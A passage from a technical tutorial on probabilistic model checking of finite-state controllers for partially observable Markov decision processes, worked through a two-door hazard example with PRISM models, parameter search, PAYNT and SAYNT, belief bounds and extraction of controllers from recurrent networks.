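For larger $k$, let $x_d$ be the probability of ending at the wrong door when correct readings outnumber wrong ones by $d$. At the ends, $x_k = 0$ and $x_{-k} = 1$. In between, $x_d = p\,x_{d+1} + q\,x_{d-1}$, which rearranges to

$$x_d - x_{d+1} = \frac{q}{p}\,(x_{d-1} - x_d).$$

Going up from $-k$, the risk thus falls by a smaller amount at each step, always $q/p$ times the previous amount. If the first $k$ falls, from $-k$ to 0, add up to $A$, the next $k$ add up to $(q/p)^k A$. All of them together take the risk from 1 to 0, so $A\,(1 + (q/p)^k) = 1$. The risk at the start is what remains to be lost between 0 and $k$:

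$$x_0 = \frac{(q/p)^k}{1+(q/p)^k} = \frac{1}{1+(p/q)^k}.$$

This equals the agent's belief, at a lead of $k$, that the hazard is behind the door it is about to open.

A longer lead costs time. Each reading raises the difference between correct and wrong readings by $p - q$ on average, and the final difference averages $k(1-2x_0)$, so the expected number of readings is $k(1-2x_0)/(p-q)$. With $p = 0.85$ the results are:

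| Required lead $k$ | Memory nodes | Probability of the wrong door | Expected readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0302 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0055 | 4.24 |

A requirement that the risk be at most 0.05 therefore rules out $k = 1$ and allows any larger lead. Much stricter requirements need only a little more memory, because every two extra nodes divide the risk by nearly 17/3. A lead of 8, which takes 15 nodes, brings the risk below one in a million.

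### The same problem in PRISM

Few controllers have a formula like this. For the others, an analyst writes a model and the tool builds the chain from it. In PRISM's language, a model consists of modules, each with its own variables and commands. A command has an optional action label in square brackets, a condition called a *guard*, and a list of updates with their probabilities. A prime marks a variable's new value.

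```
dtmc
const double p = 0.85;       // sensor accuracy
const int k = 2;             // lead needed to open a door

module environment
  hazard  : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 not placed, 1 left, 2 right
  reading : [-1..1] init 0;  // 0 none yet, 1 "left", -1 "right"
  door    : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 closed, 1 left open, 2 right open

  [place] hazard=0 -> 0.5:(hazard'=1) + 0.5:(hazard'=2);
  [read]  hazard=1 & door=0 -> p:(reading'=1) + 1-p:(reading'=-1);
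  [read]  hazard=2 & door=0 -> p:(reading'=-1) + 1-p:(reading'=1);
  [left]  door=0 -> (door'=1);
  [right] door=0 -> (door'=2);
  []      door>0 -> true;
endmodule

module controller
  lead : [-k..k] init 0;

  [read]  lead+reading > -k & lead+reading < k -> (lead'=lead+reading);
  [left]  lead+reading = -k -> true;
  [right] lead+reading = k -> true;
endmodule

label "wrong" = door>0 & door=hazard;
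```

The keyword `dtmc` declares a discrete-time Markov chain. Modules that share an action label must take that action together, and the tool multiplies the probabilities of their updates, as in the product formula. When the controller takes the `read` action, the environment draws a new reading in the same step. The query `P=? [ F "wrong" ]` returns 0.0302, as before.

The variables allow 135 combinations of values, but only 19 can occur, and the tool builds only those. The chain in the previous section had five states because it left out the steps that place the hazard and open the door, and merged situations that differ only by swapping left and right.

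If the two modules used different labels for reading, they would no longer move together. In a Markov chain, PRISM chooses among the enabled commands with equal probability, so the controller could count one reading twice or miss another. PRISM chooses the same way when commands within a single module overlap, but it displays a warning because such an overlap is usually a mistake.

### The order of acting and remembering

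In the standard definition, the controller chooses its action from the old node and then updates its memory. Suppose a programmer implements the three-node table so that the program updates the node first, then looks up the action for the new node and the same reading. A first reading of "left" moves the program from node 0 to node +1, where the entry for "left" is to open the right door. Because it counts the first reading twice, the program always opens a door after one reading, and its error is 0.15. The table meets the requirement of 0.05 only in the standard order, so the model must use the same order as the deployed program.

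Simultaneous updates can cause a milder version of the problem. In PRISM, the right-hand side of an update refers to values before the step, so `lead'=lead+reading` adds the old reading while the environment draws the next one. If the analyst let the controller open a door when `lead` alone reached 2, the controller would take an extra reading and ignore it before acting. Checking only the probability of error would miss this, because that would still be 0.0302, while the expected number of readings would rise from 2.68 to 3.68.

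In some definitions of a controller, the memory update uses the observation that arrives after the action. Junges and colleagues point out that their own definition uses that observation one step later. To represent such a controller in their form, they insert an intermediate state after every action, so that the memory can be updated with the new observation before the next action is chosen. The extra steps do not change the probability of ever reaching a state, but they do affect a requirement with a deadline, such as reaching a charger within 20 steps, unless the analyst adjusts the deadline.

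Controllers also differ in whether the action depends on the latest observation or only on the node. Hudák and colleagues use the observation because it requires fewer nodes. If the action depended only on the node, the two-door controller would need separate nodes for "open left" and "open right", for a total of five nodes instead of three when $k = 2$.

### Whether the memory records the action

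The product formula allows the memory update to depend on the action, but some definitions omit this dependence. The omission does not matter for a controller that picks actions deterministically, because the node and observation already determine the action. A controller that picks at random may need to store its choice. For example, if it chooses at random between two corridors that look alike, it cannot record which one it entered unless the update depends on the action.

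In the example from Junges and colleagues, a controller can choose $a_1$ or $a_2$ with equal probability, then move to node $n_2$ after $a_1$ and stay in $n_1$ after $a_2$. It reaches $\langle s_2,n_2\rangle$ with probability 0.3 and $\langle s_4,n_1\rangle$ with probability 0.35, but never $\langle s_2,n_1\rangle$. If the update ignores the action, a controller that still chooses $a_1$ can avoid $\langle s_2,n_1\rangle$ only by always leaving $n_1$, so it cannot reach $\langle s_4,n_1\rangle$ either. Encoding the original controller in this restricted form therefore changes its behaviour.

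An analyst can instead move the memory into the environment by copying every state once per node, adding the node to the observation, and making each action also specify the next node. A controller with $k$ nodes then becomes a memoryless policy for a larger POMDP, which helps with tools that handle only memoryless policies. Junges and colleagues prove that both encodings yield the same set of Markov chains. The proof relies on the policy being able to choose the action and the next node jointly, so this encoding is also unavailable when the memory update must ignore the action.

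### Where the noise goes

In PRISM, the state also determines the observation, according to the *Partially Observable Models* page of its manual, so the model above stores the latest reading as a variable. Once the hazard is in place, this triples the number of environment states with closed doors from two to six, because the hazard can be on either side and the latest reading can be "left", "right" or none.

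The random draw also has to happen in the right command. In the model above it is part of `read`, so each reading errs independently of the others. If the model instead drew the reading once, together with the hazard's position, and `read` returned the stored value, the sensor would still be right 85% of the time, but every reading would agree with the first. The agent would then reach any required lead without learning anything new, and the error would be 0.15 for every $k$.

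### Controllers that read hidden variables

The most dangerous encoding error makes the result look better than it is. In PRISM, a module can change only its own variables, but its guards can read those of every module. Nothing in a `dtmc` model marks `hazard` as hidden. Someone could write the controller as

```
  [right] hazard=1 -> true;
  [left]  hazard=2 -> true;
```

and the tool would correctly compute that it opens the wrong door with probability 0. The number describes a policy that the agent cannot carry out, because the agent does not know where the hazard is.

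This mistake is easy to avoid in a twenty-line model, but it can take subtler forms. The chain in the previous section tracked the number of correct readings minus the number of wrong ones. That shortcut is harmless in a symmetric calculation, but as a controller variable it would reveal where the hazard was, because the controller would know which readings were correct. For example, a controller that kept reading until correct readings outnumbered wrong ones by two would never open the wrong door.

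Information can also leak through the environment's guards. If the environment allowed `left` only when the left door was safe, a controller that offered both actions at once would always end up taking the safe one. To prevent this, Junges and colleagues require that states with the same observation have the same available actions, so the agent must be able to open the wrong door.

The error may change the result too little to notice. In the version of Orchard with hidden theft, from the previous section, policies that saw the full state had a win probability only 0.006 higher than those that did not. A safer method is to store the controller as tables indexed by node and observation and let a program generate the product, since such tables have no column for the hidden state. For a model written by hand, a program can check that any two states in the finished chain with the same node and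 observation give the same probabilities for actions and memory updates.

PRISM can also take the environment as a `pomdp` model, in which the user lists the observable variables and all others are hidden. PRISM then searches for a good policy instead of checking a given one. According to its manual, the target in the property must also be observable in this mode, meaning that if one state satisfies it, every state with the same observation must too. "The wrong door is open" meets this condition only if the agent can see what is behind a door after opening it. The condition doesn't apply to the Markov chain of a fixed controller, so an analyst can check the probability of harm that the agent would never notice.

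### Adding an automaton for a property in linear temporal logic

"Ever opening the wrong door" refers to single states, which the model checker can identify from the pair $\langle s,n\rangle$. Richer requirements depend on the order of events. For example, Carr and colleagues consider a delivery robot that must visit two locations, $G_1$ and $G_2$, infinitely often without hitting an obstacle. The robot's current position does not show how far it has got with this task.

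An automaton with four states can track progress on this requirement: "looking for $G_1$", "looking for $G_2$", "round complete" and "crashed". It starts in "looking for $G_1$", moves to "looking for $G_2$" when the robot reaches $G_1$, and moves to "round complete" when the robot then reaches $G_2$. It then returns to "looking for $G_1$". Any collision sends it to "crashed", where it stays. The robot meets the requirement exactly when the automaton enters "round complete" infinitely often.

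This is a simple case of a *deterministic Rabin automaton*, which has a list of pairs of state sets $(L_i, K_i)$. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $L_i$ infinitely often and $K_i$ only finitely often. The example needs only one pair, where $L_1$ contains "round complete" and $K_1$ is empty.

According to the PRISM manual page *Automata generation*, PRISM builds a larger product whose states are triples $\langle s,n,q\rangle$, where $q$ is the automaton's state. Whenever the environment enters a new state $s'$, the automaton reads the labels of $s'$ and moves to the one state $q'$ that its rules prescribe, so the probabilities in the product formula stay the same.

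The automaton is part of the model checker, not the agent. If the controller's tables use $q$, the agent must run the automaton itself, which it can do only if its observations reveal the relevant labels. A controller that reads "crashed" from the automaton without a collision sensor makes the same error as one that reads `hazard`.

Deterministic automata can be very large, up to doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Nondeterministic automata are often much smaller, but they rely on guesses. For example, to check that a robot eventually stays in its dock forever, such an automaton may guess the moment after which the robot never leaves. A Markov chain assigns no probability to a guess, so the ordinary product does not work. Müller, in *Alternative Automata-based Approaches to Probabilistic Model Checking*, develops methods that use restricted forms of nondeterministic automata to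 avoid the double-exponential growth. Many safety requirements don't need an automaton at all. As Carr and colleagues note, a formula with a single "eventually" or "until" is already a question about reaching certain states.

### How fast the chain grows

The number of states is at most the product of the sizes of the environment, the memory and the automaton. Extra memory adds comparatively few states, because this bound grows only linearly with memory size. The two-door model has $8k+3$ reachable states, and each unit of required lead adds two nodes and eight states.

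Carr and colleagues report the same linear growth on a larger scale. In their navigation problem, a robot crosses a square grid while an obstacle moves at random. The table gives the size of the induced chain for two handcrafted controllers.

| Grid | States with 2 nodes | States with 8 nodes | Added per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 33,357 | 133,413 | 16,676 |
| 10 × 10 | 475,053 | 1,900,197 | 237,524 |

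The 5 × 5 problem itself is listed with 2,725 states. A plain product with two memory nodes would have at most 5,450, so the encoding seems to store more than the environment's state and the memory node. The extra information makes the chain about six times as large as it would otherwise be. The choice of what to store in the state can therefore affect the chain's size as much as the number of nodes does.

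The number of environment states grows much faster than the number of memory states. The robot and the obstacle can each be in any cell, so a grid with side $c$ has about $c^4$ combinations of positions, and doubling the side multiplies them by 16. A second moving obstacle on the 10 × 10 grid would multiply them by another 100. Carr and colleagues handled a 30 × 30 grid, which they list as having about four million states. On a 40 × 40 grid they ran out of time after 100,000 seconds, mainly because building and checking the induced chain took too long.

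A model checker can shrink some chains before solving them by merging states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving into each merged group. This method is called *bisimulation minimization*, and the merged chain gives the same answers. Volk and colleagues used it to remove 95% of the states of Orchard. How much a chain shrinks depends on its symmetries and on the labels. For example, if the analyst gives the left and right doors different labels in the two-door model, the model checker can no longer merge mirror-image states.

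## Searching all controllers of a given size with parametric Markov chains

The product construction requires a finished controller. An engineer without one can leave the entries of the controller's two tables open and look for values that make the property hold. The product is then a *parametric Markov chain*, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are formulas over unknown parameters. Parameters can also describe the environment. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) uses them for quantities such as fault rates. In the search for a controller, the environment's probabilities are fixed numbers and only the controller's choices are unknown.

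### One chain for every controller with k nodes

In the example from Junges and colleagues, the chain moves from $\langle s_1,n_1\rangle$ to $\langle s_2,n_1\rangle$ with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.5$. The 0.6 comes from the environment, and the two 0.5s are the controller's probabilities of picking $a_1$ and of then staying in $n_1$. Replacing those two with parameters $p$ and $q_1$ gives $0.6 \cdot p \cdot q_1$. The controller picks $a_2$ with probability $1-p$ and then stays in $n_1$ with probability $q_2$, a third parameter.

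For a given node, all states with the same observation share the same parameters, because the controller cannot tell these states apart. If each state had its own parameters, the best values would describe a controller that sees the hidden state.

For each pair of a node and an observation, the choice of action takes $|A|-1$ parameters, because the probabilities sum to 1. The choice of next node takes another $k-1$ parameters for each action. The total is $|Z|\,k\,(k|A|-1)$, which is of order $|Z| \cdot k^2 \cdot |A|$. Before a door opens, the two-door problem has three observations ("left", "right" and no reading yet) and three actions, which gives 6 parameters for one node, 30 for two and 72 for three.

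Let $D_{\mathcal{M},k}$ be the parametric chain for a POMDP $\mathcal{M}$ and $k$ nodes, and let $D_{\mathcal{M},k}[u]$ be the ordinary chain that results from giving the parameters the values $u$. An assignment $u$ is *well-defined* if the probabilities out of every state are at least 0 and add up to 1. The correspondence theorem of Junges and colleagues states that

$$\{D_{\mathcal{M},k}[u] \mid u \text{ well-defined}\} = \{\mathcal{M}^{C} \mid C \text{ a controller with } k \text{ nodes}\},$$

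where $\mathcal{M}^{C}$ is the induced Markov chain of $C$. If an assignment meets the property, the engineer can read the controller's tables off the parameter values, and the model check that evaluated the assignment has already verified the controller. Conversely, a proof that no assignment meets the property is a proof that no controller with $k$ nodes does.

The translation also works in the other direction. Junges and colleagues show how to turn a parametric chain whose unknown probabilities all have the form $p$ or $1-p$ into a POMDP with one observation per parameter. The two search problems are therefore equally hard, and any program that solves one can be used to solve the other.

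### The two-door problem with one node and with two

Suppose a controller has one node. After the reading "left" it opens the right door with probability $a$, after "right" it opens the left door with probability $b$, and otherwise it reads again. If the hazard is on the left, each reading leads to the safe door with probability $0.85a$ and to the wrong door with probability $0.15b$. The agent therefore ends at the wrong door with probability $0.15b/(0.85a+0.15b)$. If the hazard is on the right, $a$ and $b$ swap places, so the average error is

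$$\frac12\left[\frac{0.15b}{0.85a+0.15b} + \frac{0.15a}{0.85b+0.15a}\right].$$

The error depends only on the ratio $r = b/a$. Its derivative with respect to $r$ is a positive multiple of $1/(0.85+0.15r)^2 - 1/(0.15+0.85r)^2$, which is negative for $r<1$ and positive for $r>1$. The minimum is therefore at $a=b$, where the error is 0.15, the same as for opening a door after the first reading, so randomisation cannot replace memory here. When $a=1$ and $b=0$, the agent waits for a "left" reading and then opens the right door. That reading eventually comes wherever the hazard is, so the error is 0.5.

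With two nodes it can. Let the node store the reading before the latest one, starting arbitrarily with "left". If the latest reading agrees with the node, the controller opens the opposite door with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise reads again. If they disagree, it stores the latest reading and reads again. With $p = 0.85$ and $q = 0.15$, the average error is

$$\frac{q^2 + pq\varepsilon/2}{p^2+q^2+pq\varepsilon}.$$

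For $\varepsilon = 1$ the controller is deterministic and its error is 0.099. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the error is 0.038, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks it approaches 0.0302, the error of the three-node controller. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the error because the arbitrary first node has less influence on the outcome. But the agent takes about 13.9 readings on average when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 2.68 for the three-node controller.

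At $\varepsilon = 0$ the agent never opens a door, so its probability of opening the safe one drops to 0, from close to 0.97 for tiny values of $\varepsilon$. Jumps like this can occur at parameter values that remove a transition from the chain, and many methods exclude such values. Junges and colleagues prove that excluding them loses nothing when the property asks for a probability above some threshold of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states. An upper limit on harm is different, because an agent that reads forever never opens the wrong door and so meets the limit. A search for a two-door controller should therefore require the agent to open the safe door with probability at least 0.95.

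### How hard the search is

The search is undecidable with unlimited memory, but limiting the number of nodes makes it decidable. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) restates the known result that this limited search is NP-complete for deterministic controllers. A computer can check any given controller quickly, but every known method must search through exponentially many controllers in the worst case.

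A randomised controller's table contains real numbers, and suitable values may have no short description. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding them is complete for the class ETR, named after the existential theory of the reals. ETR contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. The result holds for "at least" and "at most" thresholds, but for strict thresholds the paper proves only NP-hardness. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the problem as ETR-complete even for parametric chains without cycles.

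If the number of parameters has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. This helps little with controllers, because the number of parameters grows with the number of observations and with the square of the number of nodes.

### Finding parameter values that work

An engineer who only wants one good controller can guess, because a model checker will test the guess. Junges and colleagues tried two ways of guessing. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of assignments through the parameter space towards the best values found so far. The other method repeatedly solves simpler, convex approximations of the equations. On a small grid problem, where the aim was an expected cost of at most 4.15, the results were:

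| Nodes | Parameters | Particle swarm | Convex approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no such controller | no such controller |
| 2 | 15 | 7.4 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 63 | over 1,800 s | 64 s |
| 8 | 255 | over 1,800 s | 700 s |

Every two-node controller is also an eight-node controller with six unused nodes, so a solution exists in each of the last three rows. The extra parameters only make it harder to find. The number of states had much less effect on the running time.

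A program can also compute the probability as one formula over all the parameters, like the two-door formula above. Such formulas quickly become unmanageable. For a network benchmark with a single node, the formula had about a million terms.

### Bounding a whole region of parameters

Guessing can never show that a controller does not exist, since there are infinitely many assignments to try. *Parameter lifting* checks a whole region of assignments at once, where a region gives each parameter an interval of possible values. It drops the requirement that states with the same observation share parameters, so each state can take its own value from the interval. The problem then becomes an ordinary MDP, in which each choice is between the ends of an interval. The best value in the MDP is at least as good as that of any assignment in the region, so if it fails the property, every assignment in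 the region fails too. Otherwise the method splits the region and repeats the check on the parts, whose narrower intervals limit how much the values can differ between states with the same observation.

In the one-node version of the two-door problem, only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters and the two sides are symmetric, so it is enough to consider $a = 1$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. If the hazard is on the left, the best choice is $b=0$, and the agent always opens the safe door. If it is on the right, the best choice is $b=1$, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.85. The average, 0.925, is an upper bound for all of these controllers, so one check shows that none of them reaches 0.95. The bound is well above the true maximum of 0.85 because no single controller can use both values of $b$. To prove that none of them reaches 0.9, the method can split the interval at 0.5, which gives bounds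 of 0.870 for the lower half and 0.884 for the upper half.

Parameter lifting can also prove that every assignment in a region meets the requirement, by computing the worst value instead of the best. Junges and colleagues call such a set of controllers *permissive*. In the two-node example, every $\varepsilon$ above 0 and up to 0.257 meets the requirement of 0.95, so the deployed program does not have to match an exact probability when it makes the random choice.

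The standard method requires that each transition probability rise or fall steadily with each parameter, that every assignment in the region be well-defined, and that no transition disappear. Because of the last requirement, the interval for $b$ in the two-door calculation would have to start slightly above 0. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) removes these restrictions by using an interval model in place of the MDP. This helps with controllers that have more than two actions. If five actions may each have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, most combinations do not add up to 1, but the interval model includes only those that do.

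Heck and colleagues also reduce the loss from inconsistent choices. In their example, a single path leads to the target with probability $p(1-p)q$, where $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is $0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.7 = 0.175$. But if two states choose $p$ separately, one can use 0.6 for $p$ while the other uses 0.7 for $1-p$, so the bound is 0.294. Proving that the probability is below 0.2 would then take at least six checks on successively smaller regions. Their *big-step transformation* first merges transitions that depend on the same parameter. Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25, one check on the merged chain is enough. With this step, the method took only seconds to analyse some benchmarks with up to 100 parameters that standard parameter lifting could not handle.

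### Searching deterministic controllers with PAYNT

PAYNT searches for deterministic controllers, and there are finitely many of these for each number of nodes. A controller with $k$ nodes can be written as a table that gives one of $|A|$ actions and one of $k$ next nodes for every node and observation, so there are $(k|A|)^{k|Z|}$ possible tables. The two-door problem has 46,656 tables with two nodes and about 387 million with three. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid checking them one by one.

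PAYNT treats a whole family of tables as one MDP, in which the agent may use a different table from the family at every state. As in parameter lifting, this agent can act on the hidden state, so its best value is an upper bound for the family. If the bound is below the required value, PAYNT discards the family. If the best policy makes the same choice wherever the node and observation are the same, it is a controller in the family, and no other member does better. Otherwise, PAYNT picks an entry where the policy's choices conflict and splits the family by the possible values of that entry.

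PAYNT can also use a single failing controller to rule out others. It looks for a *counterexample*, here a small set of states that accounts for the failure even if everything outside the set goes as well as possible. Every other controller with the same entries for those states must fail too. For example, suppose a two-node controller opens the right door if its first reading is "left". It does this when the right door is the wrong one with probability $0.5 \cdot 0.15 = 0.075$, so it succeeds with probability at most 0.925, below the required 0.95, whatever its other entries are. The same bound holds if it opens the left door after a first "right", and opening the door on the reported side is worse. If the starting node never opens a door, only the other node can, and it chooses using only the latest reading, so the agent succeeds with probability at most 0.85. No deterministic two-node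 controller therefore meets the requirement, although the randomised one with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ does.

PAYNT starts with one node and adds memory only for observations where conflicting choices seem to worsen the result most. On the Hallway benchmark, where the aim is to reach a target in as few steps as possible, it searched all one-node controllers in under a second and found one that needs 18.5 steps on average. An earlier method based on mixed-integer linear programming had reached 22.2 steps after 900 seconds. With three nodes, PAYNT reached 14.9 steps in 156 seconds, while the earlier method needed 14 extra nodes and 3,345 seconds to reach 15.1. The two versions of the benchmark differ slightly, so the comparison is not exact. PAYNT did badly on Rocks, a problem with 1,645 observations. Its best controller scored 42, while Storm's belief exploration found one that scored 20 (lower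 is better).

PAYNT's default settings skip parts of the search that look unpromising, so a finished default run does not prove that no better controller exists. On one grid problem, the default search found a controller with a success probability of 0.92, while a full search found one with 0.93.

### Combining the search with belief exploration

Storm's belief exploration treats each belief the agent can reach as a state of an MDP. The best policy in this MDP is a controller with one node for each explored belief. When there are too many beliefs, Storm has to stop somewhere and estimate how well the agent would do from there on. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Search and Explore*, take this estimate from a controller that PAYNT has found. If $p_{s,n}$ is that controller's probability of reaching the target from state $s$ and node $n$, its value at belief $b$ is

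$$\max_{n} \sum_{s} b(s)\, p_{s,n}.$$

An agent can achieve this value by switching to PAYNT's controller and starting in its best node, so the combined policy is also a finite controller.

In return, PAYNT can use Storm's policy to guide its search. It first tries only the actions that the policy uses for each observation, and allows more memory for observations where the policy uses several actions. In a small example with about 20 billion three-node candidates, PAYNT alone needed 545 model checks. It found the best controller after 105 checks and used the other 440 to prove that no candidate is better. With Storm's policy as a guide, it found the best controller after 23 checks and needed about a tenth as many checks in total as it did alone.

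The combined tool, SAYNT, alternates between the two methods. In one test, the tools had 15 minutes to minimise the expected number of steps on a problem built to be hard for both methods. Storm alone reached 18,870 steps and PAYNT alone reached 8,223. Storm reached 6,471 when it used PAYNT's controller, and the full SAYNT loop reached the optimum, 4,805. Across the benchmarks, SAYNT's improvement over the better of the two tools ranged from negligible to more than 40%. SAYNT used a quarter to a third as much memory as Storm.

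SAYNT returns two controllers, one from each method. For the problem above, the belief-based one needs about 8,100 units of storage for its tables, and the search-based one needs 34 but takes 6,591 steps. An engineer who wants to read the controller may prefer the smaller table.

### What a search can prove

The claims "this controller passes", "no controller with $k$ nodes passes" and "no controller of any size passes" each need different evidence. Junges and colleagues report results for all three on a small load/unload problem, where the aim is a low expected cost.

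| Claim | What can establish it | Result for the load/unload problem |
|---|---|---|
| This controller passes | A check of its induced Markov chain | Two nodes achieve a cost of at most 10.6 (9 s) |
| No controller with $k$ nodes passes | Parameter lifting over all parameters; an exact solver for polynomial constraints; a complete PAYNT search, for deterministic controllers only | One node cannot get below 82 (under 1 s); eight nodes cannot get below 10.5 (1 s) |
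| No controller of any size passes | A bound from belief abstraction | No policy can get below 10.5 (1,356 s) |

A sound final check is enough to show that a controller meets its specification, whether the engineer found the controller by heuristic search or by a lucky guess. But if a heuristic search finds no controller that passes, one it didn't check might still pass.

A proof that no controller with $k$ nodes passes also covers all smaller controllers, but it applies only to the kind of controller searched. Randomisation can matter, as the two-door problem shows, and so can the rule for updating memory. Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in which a two-node controller reaches its target in 12 steps on average if its memory update uses the observation that arrives after the action. Without that observation, the best two-node controller averages 14 steps, and a controller needs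 at least four nodes to match the 12-step average.

No method can always decide whether some controller, of any size, meets a requirement, but an upper bound on what any policy can achieve can rule one out in some cases. Belief abstraction computes such a bound by restricting beliefs to a finite grid. When a belief falls between grid points, the method writes it as a weighted average of nearby points and moves the agent to one of them at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. This amounts to giving the agent extra information, which can only help it, so the best value on the grid is at least as high as the true optimal value.

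Suppose the two-door agent may take at most three readings, and the grid contains only the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1. A first "left" reading gives the belief 0.85, which is 0.7 times 1 plus 0.3 times 0.5. In the abstraction, each reading from 0.5 therefore reveals the hazard with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the belief at 0.5. This gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.3^3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.9865$ on the probability of success after three readings, which is too high to rule out 0.95. Adding 0.15 and 0.85 to the grid lowers the bound to 0.939, which in this case is the exact optimum. This proves that no policy limited to three readings can reach 0.95, however much memory it has. Without a limit on readings, no such proof is possible, because the agent can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1 by waiting until one side leads by enough readings.

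These bounds vary widely in quality. Andriushchenko and colleagues list them for their 2023 benchmarks, using the technique from *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*. For the problem on which SAYNT reached 4,805 steps, the bound is also 4,805, so more memory cannot help. For a benchmark version of the two-door problem with rewards, the best controller found earns 50.38 and the bound is 159. A much better controller may exist, or the bound may be loose.

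## Extracting a checkable controller from a recurrent neural network

Searching directly for a controller gets harder as the model grows and the controller needs more memory. Reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error in simulation, can handle much larger models because it doesn't have to list their states. But it produces a recurrent network, and a model checker requires the controller as a table. *Extraction* means building a finite-state controller that imitates the network, so that a tool such as Storm can check that controller.

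### Why a network's memory does not fit into the product

The product construction pairs each environment state with each memory node, so it needs a finite number of nodes. A recurrent network stores a vector of real numbers instead. A toy network for the two-door problem shows why this matters. Its memory is a single number $h$, which starts at 0 and changes with every reading:

$$h' = 0.8\,h + x,$$

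where $x$ is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right". The agent opens the right door when $h$ reaches 1.6, opens the left door when $h$ falls to −1.6, and otherwise reads again. Two "left" readings at the start bring $h$ to 1.8, so the agent opens the right door, just as it would with the three-node controller, which waits until one side leads by two.

The three-node controller returns to node 0 whenever the readings cancel out. In the toy network, $h$ does not return to 0, because older readings count for less. "Left, right" leaves $h$ at −0.2, while "right, left" leaves it at 0.2. Every sequence of readings produces a different value of $h$, so the product would need new states for each sequence, and the model checker would never finish building it.

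Most of these distinctions hardly affect what the agent does. Extraction therefore depends on finding values of the memory that can share a node.

### Rounding the memory

The most direct approach is to round the hidden vector. Carr and colleagues adapted *quantised bottleneck insertion*, a technique by Koul, Fern and Greydanus that adds a small network to the trained one. An encoder compresses the hidden vector into $B$ numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. A decoder then turns the rounded numbers back into a vector that the rest of the network can use. This gives at most $3^B$ different memories, each of which becomes a node. With $B = 8$, there can be 6,561 nodes, although actual runs may visit far fewer.

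One unit is enough for the toy network. As long as neither side has ever led by two, $h$ lies between −5/9 and 5/9 when the sides are level, and above 5/9 when "left" leads by one. Rounding $h$ at these two points gives three nodes, for leads of −1, 0 and +1.

The researchers fill the memory-update table by running the modified network in the model many times and recording the old node, the action, the next observation and the new node at each step. They fill the action table by giving the network every combination of node and observation and copying the action probabilities it returns.

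Rounding can merge memories that lead to different actions. After "left, right, left, right, left", the toy network's memory is about 0.74. Another "left" raises it only to 1.59, so the agent keeps reading. After a single "left", the memory is 1, and another "left" makes the agent open the door. Both memories round to node +1, which has only one table entry for the reading "left". If that entry contains the more common action, the extracted controller opens the door in both cases. It is then exactly the three-node controller, with its error of 0.0302, but the toy network behaves slightly differently.

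### Learning the table from behaviour

Other methods use only the network's behavior, not its hidden vector. Hudák and colleagues apply one of these, Alergia, to runs of the network in a simulated model. Alergia arranges the recorded observations and actions in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges points in the tree if the data show no statistically significant difference in what follows them. The merged tree is the controller, and its probabilities come from the frequencies in the data.

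In the two-door problem, runs continue in much the same way after "left, right" as after "right, left", so Alergia would merge these two points with the start. Only 1.6% of runs begin with "left, right, left, right", so a small sample would miss the toy network's odd behaviour after that sequence. With a very large sample, Alergia would detect it, but would also detect ever finer differences, and the controller would keep growing.

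If the network behaves exactly like some finite controller, Alergia finds an equivalent one given enough data. Otherwise the size of the extracted controller depends on the sample, and the user cannot easily control that size. In tests on seven models, Alergia produced controllers with 4 to 20 nodes on average.

A learning algorithm can also query a policy for its action after a particular history, rather than wait for that history to appear in a sample. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, with a method based on Angluin's $L^*$ algorithm. They query a planner, which searches for a good action after any given history, rather than a neural network. A trained network could answer the same queries if it always chose its most probable action.

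The learner keeps a table with one row for each sequence of observations and one column for each possible continuation. Each entry lists the actions the planner would choose during that continuation. Rows with identical entries become a single memory node. If extending a row's sequence by one observation gives entries that match no existing row, the learner adds a node.

Storm then checks the resulting controller. If the controller fails, Storm returns a set of runs that account for the failure. The learner searches these runs for a point where the planner would have acted differently, and adds a column that separates the histories it had wrongly merged. If the planner would have acted the same way throughout, the method stops without a controller that passes.

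In one example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot must stay on the grid and avoid bad cells forever, with probability above 0.7. The learner's first controller has one node and always moves right, which eventually takes the robot off the grid. After one correction, the learner finds a four-node controller that moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. The robot stays safe if all three moves right succeed, which happens with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the controller meets the requirement.

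The method can find controllers with many nodes. For a corridor where the robot must move right 50 times and then down, it found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none in 600 seconds. The method performs poorly when there are many different observations, and the models in its main tests had at most about 400 states.

### A surrogate network with a fixed number of nodes

Lexpop, the tool by Hudák and colleagues, offers Alergia and a second method that lets the user limit the number of nodes in advance. This method trains a second network, the *surrogate*, to imitate the original. The surrogate's memory is one of $k$ nodes. The surrogate uses the current node and observation to compute a probability for each action and each possible next node. Training adjusts these probabilities so that the surrogate assigns a high probability to the actions that the original network took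 in the recorded runs.

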